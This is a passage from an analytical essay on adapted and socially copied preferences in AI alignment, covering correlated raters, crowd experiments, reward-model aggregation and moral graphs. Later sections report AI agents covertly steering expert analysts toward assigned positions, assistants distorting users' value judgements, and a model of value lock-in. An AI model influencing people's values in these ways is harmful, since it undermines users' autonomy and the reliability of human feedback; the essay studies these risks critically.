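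| She was raised to think that wives shouldn't earn, agrees, and can't pay for a doctor | Less clearly, as she gave nothing up | Yes | Yes | Not unless someone coerces her | Yes, if better conditions might change her mind |
| She would enjoy a laboratory, but stays at home to keep her mother-in-law's help | No | Not the preference, but she lacks a fair choice | No | No | No |

A careers assistant would see much the same application history in all three cases.

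### Adapted preferences as a target for AI

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Russell explains what he means by a preference with a thought experiment in which a person watches two detailed films of lives she might lead and says which she would rather have. The films would help if Noura had simply never seen what laboratory work is like. But she would watch them with the tastes she has now, and might still reject the life she once wanted.

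Russell also worries that a machine might satisfy people's preferences by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy. A machine that controlled which jobs women like Noura heard about could do this without persuading anybody. It could show them fewer jobs until they stopped hoping for more, and then satisfy their preferences almost perfectly.

Gabriel cites adaptation as one reason not to align AI with the preferences people reveal through their behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, he says that people in deprived circumstances may mistakenly believe they are entitled to hope for no more than they have, so an AI that follows their preferences may act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. In a shorter summary of the paper, he says that people may also lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. These explanations call for different help. If Noura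 thinks she has no right to a laboratory job, the assistant can tell her about the law. If she is protecting herself from disappointment, hearing about her rights won't help much unless a job is actually available to her.

Gabriel thinks correcting preferences for ignorance and bad reasoning would not be enough, because a well-informed and consistent person can still want things that harm her. He sees more promise in aligning AI with people's interests, partly because accounts of wellbeing based on capabilities have found some support across cultures. But knowing people's interests doesn't settle how to weigh one person's claims against another's, so he looks for principles that people with different values could accept as fair, such as human rights, or rules they would choose without knowing their own position in society. Someone who didn't know whether she would be Noura or Noura's father-in-law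 would probably want women to be free to take or refuse laboratory jobs.

Li's complaint that alignment researchers treat satisfying preferences as a proxy for welfare is especially serious for people like Sen's widows, because the proxy is least reliable for people with the lowest expectations. Ghafouri and colleagues' signs of a genuine preference would not reveal this failure in Noura's case, because she has stated the same preference for years, her behaviour matches it, and it fits with her other attitudes. Kanwal and Tran's layers of preference would help if Noura wished she still wanted to work in a laboratory, but her higher commitments may have adapted along with her everyday wants.

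### The paternalism objection

Suppose the designers decide that Noura's preference is adapted and have the assistant discount it. She asks for better-paid work from home, and the assistant fills her results with laboratory jobs. Her father once decided where she could work, then her husband's family did, and now a software company does, with good intentions like her father's.

To discount her preference, the company needs a view of what a good life is for her, and that view will come from its staff rather than from her. Most of them have never lived in a family like hers, and they may have adapted to their own constraints too. A programmer who sees his children for an hour a day and says he doesn't mind could easily have adapted his preferences to his job, but nobody designs a careers assistant to steer him away from it. People are quicker to see adapted preferences in those who are poorer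 than they are or live further away.

Noura also has no way to prove the company wrong. If she says that she has thought about it and likes working at home, the designers can treat her answer as further evidence that she has adapted to her constraints. And she would bear the consequences of their mistakes. She knows what would happen to her marriage if she applied to a hospital, while the designers are guessing and won't be there when her husband finds out. Even if they are right about what would be good for her, they are discounting her word, just as the people who restricted her options did.

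This is a powerful objection to overriding her preference, but following it isn't neutral either. If the assistant shows women home-based work because women like them have chosen it before, it helps to enforce the family's rule, including against women who never agreed with it. Nussbaum would add that guaranteeing someone an opportunity doesn't force her to take it. The objection is therefore much stronger against an AI that decides for Noura than against one that gives her more options.

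### Overriding, widening and asking again

The survey company's trial suggests that 82 out of a hundred women who hadn't heard about men's support would choose to work from home, and that telling them about it would lead about 15 of the 82 to choose the malls instead. An assistant that decided that preferences for home-based work were adapted, and booked everyone into the malls, would also overrule the other 67. Some of the 67 may have adapted to constraints that the information didn't remove, and others may just hate shopping malls, but the trial can't distinguish between them. It also doesn't show whether the 15 had been hiding a wish to go out to work or had stopped having one, though telling them about men's support helped them in either case.

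An assistant can widen Noura's options in the same way. It can list home-based jobs first, as she asked, then add a few that deal with likely obstacles, such as work at a laboratory that employs only women and provides transport. It can also tell her what men in surveys say about women's work. Its designers still influence her by choosing what to add, since nobody can show her everything, but she can ignore the additions. The assistant can tell her about a job with transport and childcare, but an employer or a government has to provide those services.

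Asking again is useful when something has changed. Noura may think differently once her youngest child starts school, or once a cousin takes a job in a clinic without bad consequences. The assistant could ask whether she would like to hear about other kinds of work, and accept her answer. Asking every week would suggest that it didn't believe her the first time, and she may eventually say yes to make it stop. The assistant should also consider who else might see the question. If her husband reads her phone, she may have to give an answer meant for him, and the question alone could get her into trouble.

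Deferring to people is harder to defend when an AI distributes something among many of them. If a health service near Calcutta in 1944 had sent doctors to the people who said they were ill, most of the doctors would have gone to the widowers. It could have sent doctors to the widows as well, based on medical examinations or death rates, and any widow who didn't want a doctor could still have refused.

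## Adding up preferences people have copied from each other

A company with a thousand employees asks an AI to choose between a long working day and a short one. The AI surveys the staff, and all thousand rank the long day first. But most of them, like Lena, came to prefer it because their colleagues did.

The AI could treat the rankings as votes on this company's hours. Each employee then counts once, however she formed her preference, because she will have to work those hours. Or the AI could treat the rankings as evidence that long days are good for people, and use them to advise employees elsewhere. Copied rankings add little to that evidence. If ten employees tried both kinds of day and the other 990 copied them, the AI has only ten people's experience to learn from.

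An AI that confuses votes with evidence can make two mistakes. If it told Lena that a thousand people couldn't be wrong, it would be passing off ten people's experience as a thousand's. If it gave the 990 almost no say in their own hours, it would be ignoring people because they are easily influenced. This would be especially unfair to close-knit communities. A village where people learn from their neighbours would get fewer votes than a city district with the same population.

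Votes can still go wrong if employees hide what they want. A secret ballot solves much of this problem without requiring anyone to decide whose preferences are authentic.

### How much a thousand ratings are worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated ratings are worth as evidence. Suppose that $n$ raters estimate the same thing, that each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two raters have correlation $\rho$. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same error. The variance of their average is then

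$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

For independent raters it would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the $n$ correlated raters are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters are worth about 10. A hundred are worth about 9, and no number of them is worth more than 10. A developer who already had a hundred such raters would learn more from one person whose errors were unrelated to theirs than from 900 more of the same kind.

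The formula applies to correlated errors, and people can agree without sharing errors. If a thousand people add up a restaurant bill and all get the same total, their agreement is strong evidence, because any of them could have caught a mistake. If 999 of them copied the total from the first, they would have copied her mistake too. The thousand answers look the same in both cases. (People who check for themselves can still share an error, for instance if the bill has a misprint.)

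Shared taste isn't an error either. Nearly everyone prefers ripe peaches to unripe ones, and a caterer should count a thousand such preferences as a thousand, not ten, because a thousand people will enjoy the ripe peaches. But the raters' shared tastes may not extend to other people. If the raters are all ambitious 25-year-olds, their liking for long workdays is better evidence about other ambitious 25-year-olds than about their parents.

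A developer can't work out $\rho$ from the raters' agreement alone. If the questions had known answers, the developer could check how often raters made the same mistakes, but questions about working hours don't. Preventing copying by having raters work separately is usually easier than estimating afterwards how much they copied.

### What happens when a crowd compares notes

The average of many people's guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses. The *diversity prediction theorem* gives the exact relationship. If people make guesses $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with average $\bar{x}$, and the truth is $\theta$, then

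$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

The collective error, on the left, equals the average individual error minus the diversity of the guesses. Suppose four people guess how many hours a week Lena's colleagues work, and the true figure is 50. The table shows their guesses before they talk and two ways they might influence one another.

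| | Guesses | Average guess | Average individual error | Diversity | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before they talk | 44, 48, 56, 60 | 52 | 44 | 40 | 4 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 48, 50, 54, 56 | 52 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the highest guess | 52, 54, 58, 60 | 56 | 46 | 10 | 36 |

When everyone moves towards the average, the individual guesses improve a lot but the average doesn't change, so an AI that uses the average gains nothing. When everyone instead moves towards the person who guessed 60, the guesses end up just as close together but their average is much worse. An AI that saw only the later guesses could not tell from their closeness which had happened.

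The theorem follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any set of guesses. Adding wild guesses increases diversity but also raises the average individual error, so more diversity isn't always better.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered each question five times. Between answers, students saw the group's average estimate, everyone's estimates, or neither. The researchers paid them only for accuracy, so the students had no reason to agree for its own sake.

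When students learned about each other's estimates, the estimates converged, but their collective error fell only slightly. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's estimates than the middle, so anyone who consulted the group would have been more likely to be misled about where the answer lay. These students also became more confident than those who had learned nothing about the others' estimates.

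A few enormous guesses pulled the crowd's ordinary average for Switzerland's population density up to 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. The researchers instead used the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of huge guesses, and got 132.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron were surprised by this result and ran a similar experiment in which people could also explain their estimates (*The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, 2014). Students in Pennsylvania answered 16 questions, discussed each one online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and answered again. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who worked alone didn't improve significantly on any. For the circumference of the Earth, the typical error in one set of groups fell from 20,500 miles to about 7,100.

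These results conflict less than they seem to. Gürçay and colleagues' figures are for individual estimates, and the theorem implies that individuals in Zurich improved too, since the diversity of their estimates fell sharply while their collective error fell slightly. But discussion probably also helped. A student who remembers how long it takes to fly around the world can give the others a reason for an estimate, which they wouldn't get from seeing only the number.

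Other experiments conflict with the Zurich result about the crowd itself. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* describes one in which influence made the group's average more accurate when everyone had the same number of contacts. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to explain such differences by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of influence depends on people's first guesses. When a few guesses are wildly high, giving some members more influence than others can make the group more accurate, because the wild guesses then count for less. When the guesses are more evenly spread, unequal influence tends to make the group less accurate. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical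 model, and argues that it makes no sense to ask whether influence is good or bad for crowds in general.

All these experiments used questions with a correct answer. A developer who asks raters whether Lena should take the long-hours job can't check whether discussion brought them closer to the truth. The developer can, however, record each rater's opinion before the raters see one another's views, and again after they exchange reasons. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* suggests using differences in how strongly people resist influence, instead of counting everyone equally. That may work for facts, if people who know more are harder to persuade. It is riskier for preferences, because some people who never change their minds are just stubborn.

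### Filtering preferences before counting them

Even when an AI treats preferences as votes, some philosophers would leave certain preferences out. The best-known argument is in Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), which distinguishes *personal preferences*, about what one will have or do oneself, from *external preferences*, about what other people should get. If a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, some residents who never swim may want the pool because they admire swimmers. Dworkin thinks counting their preferences is a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from their own preferences and again from other people's approval. He worries more about preferences that come from contempt. If many people want a racial minority to have less, and a government counts that preference, then what members of the minority get depends on how much others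 respect them.

H. L. A. Hart objected in "Between Utility and Rights" (1979) that nobody's preference counts twice here, since the swimmer and her admirer each have one vote. His objection seems right about the arithmetic, but it doesn't address Dworkin's concern about contempt.

Dworkin's distinction allows preferences that come from ordinary conformity. Lena wants long hours for herself, so her preference is personal even though she got it from her colleagues. But their external preferences may still affect the count by shaping hers. Suppose they want everyone to stay late and sneer at people who don't. A filter would remove that preference from their votes, but if the sneering has made Lena want to stay late, it would keep hers. Dworkin knew that the two kinds of preference could be hard to separate. His example is a white applicant who wants a mostly white law school for himself, but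 only because of his prejudice. He concluded that people need rights that a majority can't override. At the company, that might be a right to leave at six without penalty, which would protect people without requiring the AI to sort their preferences.

The utilitarian John Harsanyi thought that social decisions should add up people's preferences, but in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977) he excludes antisocial ones, such as sadism, envy and malice. He argues that utilitarians care about preferences out of goodwill towards people, and goodwill towards one person can't require helping him to hurt another. This would exclude an employee's wish to see colleagues who leave early humiliated, whether she thought of it herself or learned it from her team. Her wish to work the same hours as the team would still count, because it harms nobody in itself.

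Harsanyi also wanted to count people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. This test would exclude any preference that rests on a mistake, whether or not it was copied.

In "Laundering Preferences" (1986), Robert Goodin argues more generally for filtering preferences before adding them up, as well as blocking bad outcomes afterwards. He points out that people already filter their own preferences. Someone who argues for a policy in public has to leave out motives she would be ashamed to admit, and she may have preferences she would rather not have. If Lena wishes she didn't care who leaves first, Goodin's argument gives an AI some reason to leave that concern out. But public argument is an unreliable filter for conformity. Speaking in front of others may discourage spite, but it also encourages people to repeat what the group thinks,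 as with Kuran's East Germans, who were least honest in public.

Dworkin, Harsanyi and Goodin give reasons to exclude contempt, malice and preferences that people disown, but none gives a reason to exclude a harmless preference just because the person copied it. Designers who wanted an AI to give such preferences less weight when adding up people's preferences would need a separate argument, such as a theory of autonomy. They would also have to explain why people who fail the theory's test should have less say over their own lives.

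### What reward models do with a majority

When developers train one model on many people's ratings, they have to settle disagreements between raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that analyses this step using social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, a standard reward model ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative.

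Suppose a hundred raters compare three answers to Lena's question, one that praises ambition, one that praises free evenings, and one that is balanced. Fifty-five raters like the ambitious answer best and the one about evenings least. The other 45 like the balanced answer best and the ambitious one least. The ambitious answer beats each alternative 55 to 45, so it wins 55 per cent of its comparisons. The balanced answer loses to the ambitious one but beats the one about evenings 100 to 0, so it wins 72.5 per cent and comes first, although most raters prefer the ambitious answer.

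A Borda score therefore favours answers that few people dislike over answers that divide people. This gives minorities some protection, although critics complain that it also rewards blandness. Conformity can remove that protection. If 12 of the 45 adopt the majority's ranking, the ambitious answer moves into first place with 67 per cent, against 66.5 for the balanced one. The reward model contains no record that the 12 used to rank the answers differently.

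In practice, minorities often have less protection than this. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the raters' split on each comparison with the majority's choice before training. The ambitious answer then wins both its comparisons, and the result would be the same if all hundred raters had preferred it.

Developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, and this can enlarge the majority again. In the ideal case, the probability of an answer $y$ after training is

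$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is its probability before this stage, $r(y)$ is its score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose there are two answers that start out equally likely, and 55 per cent of raters prefer the first, which gives it a lead of about 0.2. With $\beta$ at 1, the model gives the first answer 55 per cent of the time. With $\beta$ at 10 it does so 88 per cent of the time, and with $\beta$ at 20, 98 per cent. Researchers call this narrowing *preference collapse*. If raters have copied one another, the majority was already too large as evidence before training began.

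Comparisons also don't show how much people care about their preferences. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison from each rater can't distinguish a population where everybody is indifferent from one split evenly between people with strong opposing views. A rater who copied a ranking she barely cares about therefore counts as much as one whose health depends on the answer. Asking each rater for two comparisons can help under fairly mild assumptions, and so can recording how long she takes to decide.

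Halpern and colleagues describe a correction for a different kind of copying. A language model often produces many versions of the same answer, which can distort a reward model's scores, so their method gives an answer less weight when many similar answers surround it. A developer could weight raters in a similar way, so that people who copied one another shared a weight. This would correct the evidence in roughly the same way as the formula for effective sample size, but if the ratings were counted as votes, it would take votes away from people who agree with their friends.

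*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies showing that standard preference training can give minority groups too little weight. It proposes estimating each person's preferences separately and then maximising total welfare within limits, such as a cap on how much any person or group may lose. This could protect people at the company who openly prefer a short day, but it would do less for people who have come to share the majority's ranking, because the method takes each person's preferences as given.

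### Asking which value is wiser

Another approach is to ask people why they prefer something before combining their answers. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose a *moral graph*, a record of people's values and of which ones they consider wiser in a given situation. They define a value as what a person pays attention to when making a choice that matters to her, leaving out merely practical considerations. If a chatbot asked Lena what she pays attention to when she decides to stay late, she might describe the moment when a hard problem starts to make sense, or she might say that she looks to see which colleagues are still at their desks.

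Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion. In another, a parent can't get a ten-year-old to do his homework. The third asks what weapons the rioters of January 6 used. The process then had these steps:

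1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and about choices in her own life, until it could summarise her value on a card. It managed this with 97 per cent of participants.
2. The system merged cards that expressed the same value.
3. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and judged whether the person in the story had become wiser.
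4. When most participants who judged a move agreed that it was a gain in wisdom, the system added an arrow between the two values.
5. An algorithm called PageRank, originally designed to rank web pages, picked the winning values. A value scores highly if people consider it wiser than values that themselves score highly.

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of judgements. Half of the participants finished within 15 minutes, and 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process.

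The system merges matching cards, so a value enters the graph once whether one person holds it or a hundred do. Unlike in a vote, people can't push a value to the top just by adopting it. A value with few holders can also win. Among women who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank ranking as more participants' judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph can find relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance. The evidence is slight because it covers only one value on one question.

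They also argue that the interviews make social pressure less effective, because someone who has never lived by a value will struggle to describe what it makes her notice. That seems right for slogans and lip service. One participant began by saying that abortion would be murder, and ended with a card about following one's religious beliefs. But after a year of late evenings, Lena could describe working late in detail, including what she likes about it. An interview could show that she has internalised the preference, but not whether she would have had it without her colleagues.

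When participants judge which value is wiser, they may still be conforming, since people learn partly from those around them what a wise person is like. All the participants were American, and Klingefjord and colleagues don't know whether the method would work in countries with very different cultures. Like coherent extrapolated volition, the moral graph aims at a wiser version of what people want, but with the moral graph people judge each step themselves, using the ideas of wisdom they already have.

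The stories could also create agreement. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the move from one value to the other look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants judged whether it was one. If a story is more persuasive than it should be, it will mislead many readers in the same direction, so their errors will be correlated even if they never meet. Adding readers will do little to correct those errors. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people, and suggest replacing the stories with real accounts from users' conversations.

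Participants had the clearest opportunity to conform at the end, when each saw her own value alongside one that others had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise. Klingefjord and colleagues asked whether this position was fair, and 89 per cent said yes. In an appendix, they give the same figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the wiser one over their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone can lose a vote, think the result fair, and still prefer her own value.

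On either description, people gave their opinion after learning what others had decided, as participants did in the face-rating experiments. Some may have recognised a better value when they saw it, while others may have deferred to the vote. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by reversing the positions shown to a random half of the participants, so that people whose value had won would be told it had lost. If nearly nine in ten of that half still called the result fair, their approval would be poor evidence that the graph had put the values in the right order.

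## When the AI is itself a source of conformity

An assistant that advises Lena also affects what she wants. Suppose it wrongly concludes that she is keen on long hours. It shows her jobs with long hours, describes them warmly, and drafts a message to a recruiter in which she calls herself ambitious. She sends the message, gets flattering replies and starts to like the idea. The assistant then observes that she is keener on long hours than before, and becomes more confident that it was right about her.

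A small calculation shows how far this can go. Put Lena at 0.4 on the earlier scale from 0 (shorter hours) to 1 (long hours), and suppose the assistant's first estimate is 0.8. In each round, she moves a tenth of the way towards the estimate, and the assistant moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards her. If nothing else influences her, they end up at the same point:

$$\frac{\lambda V_0 + \alpha M_0}{\lambda + \alpha}.$$

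Here $V_0$ is where she started, $M_0$ is the first estimate, $\lambda$ is the speed at which the assistant learns, and $\alpha$ is the strength of its pull on her. When $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.1, the estimate and Lena's preferences meet at 0.6. Anyone who then checked the estimate against her preferences would find it perfectly accurate, although half of the error disappeared because Lena changed. If she moved three times as fast as the assistant learned, her change would account for three-quarters of the correction.

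In this example the assistant has no taste of its own and only pulls Lena towards its picture of her. If the picture is out of date, the assistant may keep her attached to values she would otherwise have outgrown, which researchers call *value lock-in*. An assistant can also have leanings from its training or its developers. Because millions of people may use the same model, those leanings could make its users more alike.

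### Fifty analysts and their agents

In October 2026 three Anthropic researchers, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, published an experiment with AI agents that did have leanings. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they recruited 61 analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and the other 11 chose to work without an agent. All 61 had to assess a fictional farm advisory programme and recommend whether to expand or stop it.

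Each analyst had to make four choices about method, each with two reasonable options. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* explains that they could, for example, measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield per unit of cost. They also had to decide how to compare the farms, how to weight the data, and whether to cover the whole cooperative or only the farms that had enrolled. A coin flip determined which option the agent had to argue for. The agent could not distort the data, and it had to change its position if the evidence went against that option. Nobody told the analysts that their agents had been assigned options to argue for.

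On average, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the agents had no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the figures for each choice: 92 per cent for the measure of productivity, 90 for the weighting, 82 for the comparison and 81 for which farms to cover.

Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued for the other option, but only 6 per cent of the time when it agreed with them. This means that few of them would have changed their minds anyway.

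A rough measure of the influence comes from assuming, as earlier for the Swiss political questions, that a share $c$ of people simply follow the others. People would then choose the agent's option $(1+c)/2$ of the time on average. A rate of 86 per cent gives $c = 0.72$, compared with 0.38 in Bern. But the confederates in Bern were strangers who only said yes or no, whereas the agents gave reasons to people who were in the middle of a technical task and may not have had a view yet.

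Few of the analysts acknowledged the agent's influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent said explicitly that the arguments came from the AI. In the final questionnaire, 52 per cent said the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agents had influenced these analysts about as much as those who gave the agent more of the credit. A developer who built a value model from the analysts' explanations would attribute the agent's reasons to the analysts.

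The agents had less effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured something else. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was statistically significant in a simple analysis (p = 0.037) but not in the main one, which adjusted for differences between participants (p = 0.069). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. By that stage the analysts had numerical results to compare with a set threshold, which left less room for argument. But the choices they had already made with the agent could have affected those results.

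The experiment covered one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers also strengthened the agents' preferences to measure the effect, so 86 per cent isn't an estimate of what happens in ordinary work. The choices were about statistical methods, and people may hold weaker views on those than on their own lives. Still, some of the choices involved values, such as whether a farm should get the most from its land or from its money, which depends partly on what the farmers want.

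Working with an agent may also have helped. The analysts who used one took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those who worked alone, and 3 of the 50 made serious errors of method, compared with 6 of the 11 who worked alone. But the analysts who chose to work alone had less experience on average, which could explain both differences.

### Whether persuasion by one adviser is conformity

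TecnoAndroid reasonably objects to the more alarming readings of the experiment, on the grounds that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. A single adviser also isn't a group. We wouldn't call it conformity if Lena slept more because a doctor explained why she should.

But most of the analysts whose agent persuaded them to measure yield per hectare would presumably have chosen yield per unit of cost if the coin had landed the other way. Like jurors who hear only one of the two lawyers, they could reason carefully from what they heard and still reach a conclusion that depended on which side was presented. Both options were defensible, so this could happen without anyone making a mistake.

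The results don't show whether the analysts were persuaded by the arguments or deferred to the agent. Researchers could find out by having some agents state a preference without giving reasons, and others present both cases without stating a preference. If the preference alone had nearly as much effect as the arguments, the analysts would look more like people who follow a majority because they assume it knows something.

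Bare suggestions can have large effects when people are unsure. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. The researchers gave some of them AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong. These people admitted ignorance much less often, and their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the AI, but their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. This is roughly consistent with the earlier experiments on conformity, where money did little to stop people from following the majority when the task was hard.

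A person persuaded by an agent may not have conformed, but many people persuaded by copies of the same agent can look much like a conforming group. Suppose fifty research teams use agents with the same preference. Each team adopts the preference with probability 0.72 and otherwise picks an option at random. The choices of any two teams then have a correlation of 0.72², or about 0.52. By the formula for correlated raters, the fifty teams provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Since no team has seen another's work, they might sincerely describe their agreement as independent confirmation. Herdağdelen and colleagues give a similar warning about scientific research, public policy and the evaluation of AI systems. Anyone who later adopted the view because fifty teams agreed on it would be conforming in the ordinary sense, to a majority created by the agents' arbitrary preference.

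### Advice that people ask for

Outside experiments, people often ask an AI what they should value or do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic says the conversations came from one week in December 2025. The researchers filtered out purely technical conversations, had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the potential for each kind of distortion from none to severe, and checked its ratings against human labels.

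About one conversation in 2,100 had severe potential to distort the user's value judgements, or roughly 700 in a sample of that size. Mild potential was much more common, at about one in 70. In typical cases, Claude called someone's behaviour "toxic" or "manipulative", or told users definitively what to prioritise in their relationships. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of potential distortion, about 9.5 per cent. The rate for education and careers, which would include Lena's questions, was under 1 per cent.

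These figures count risky conversations rather than people whose values changed. A rater who sees one conversation can tell that Claude gave a verdict on a user's marriage, but usually can't tell what the user thought of the marriage a month before. The rates could therefore be too high, if many users already agreed with the verdict, or too low, if influence builds up over many conversations that each look harmless.

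The definition of distortion also depends on which values a person really holds. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit her job, who starts to give more weight to titles or pay than to the creative fulfilment she actually values. Lena's colleagues changed her priorities in much the same way, and the tests of authenticity give different answers about whether that was distortion. There are reasons to be stricter with an assistant than with colleagues. Lena can compare her colleagues with one another and see how their own choices have turned out, and none of them is advising millions of other people at the same time. On the other hand, her colleagues may want her to stay late so that they don't have to, and an assistant has no such interest.

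Most users asked Claude questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answers with little argument. They were also more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. But approval fell below average when a user seemed to have acted on distorted values, or to have sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. A developer who trained a model on immediate approval would therefore reward some advice that people later wished they hadn't taken. The size of this effect is uncertain because people who rate conversations may not be typical. Moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic can't say whether the AI, the users or their reasons for giving feedback had changed.

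### A model of lock-in

Some influences are too slow for an experiment of an hour or a week of conversations to detect. Tomašev and colleagues study them with the model whose updating rule for the assistant appeared earlier. Everyone in it has a personal assistant, and a person's own values change according to the rule

$$V(t+1) = V(t) + w_{\text{explore}}\,\varepsilon + w_{\text{soc}}\bigl(\bar{V}(t) - V(t)\bigr) + \alpha\bigl(M(t) - V(t)\bigr) + w_{\text{learn}}\bigl(E(t) - V(t)\bigr).$$

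The first added term is exploration, a small random change. The next two pull her towards her neighbours' average values, $\bar{V}$, and her assistant's estimate, $M$. The last is learning from experience, which moves her towards $E$, the values that would serve her best in her present social conditions. Each weight sets how strong an influence is.

Suppose that conditions change steadily, so that $E$ moves a distance $v$ at every step, and leave out exploration and other people. The person eventually moves at the same speed as $E$ but some way behind it. Her assistant follows her in turn. Because it closes only a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap at each step, it stays $v/\lambda$ behind her and pulls her back by $\alpha v/\lambda$. Her learning has to make up for that pull and also keep her moving at speed $v$, so the distance between her and $E$ settles at

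$$\frac{v}{w_{\text{learn}}}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

The table gives the resulting delay when the learning weight is 0.05.

| Pull of the AI $\alpha$ | Learning rate of the AI $\lambda$ | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 60 |

When the AI's learning rate is 0.1, raising its pull from 0 to 0.1 doubles the person's delay from 20 steps to 40. An assistant that learns quickly does much less harm, because its model of her is never far out of date.

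A sudden change can have worse effects. In one simulation, Tomašev and colleagues moved the best values a long way in a single step. People whose assistants had a weak pull ($\alpha = 0.1$) recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a strong pull ($\alpha = 0.5$) remained badly adapted. The second group kept using their assistants because, in the model, people use an assistant more when its picture of them is accurate, whether or not their values suit their conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. Flattery makes it harder to escape, because users then overestimate how well the assistant understands them.

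People's values also affect the conditions they live in. In an extension of the model, institutions move towards the population's average values with a responsiveness $\kappa$, while outside forces push conditions along at speed $v_{\text{exo}}$. Conditions then change at the speed

$$\frac{v_{\text{exo}}}{1 + \dfrac{\kappa}{w_{\text{learn}}}\left(1 + \dfrac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}.$$

With $\kappa$ and the learning weight both at 0.05 and $\lambda$ at 0.1, society changes at half the outside speed if the assistants have no influence, and at a third of it if $\alpha$ is 0.1. If Lena's colleagues all had assistants that kept reminding them how much they liked long hours, the firm would be slower to change its hours, and the assistants would go on observing people who worked late.

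### Whether assistants make people alike

The model also produces convergence, but the assistants don't cause it. Suppose that two people influence each other, and that the best values are +1 for one and −1 for the other and never change. By symmetry, if the first person ends up at $V$, the other ends up at $-V$. The first stops moving when the social pull on her balances what she learns from experience:

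$$w_{\text{soc}}\,(2V) = w_{\text{learn}}\,(1 - V).$$

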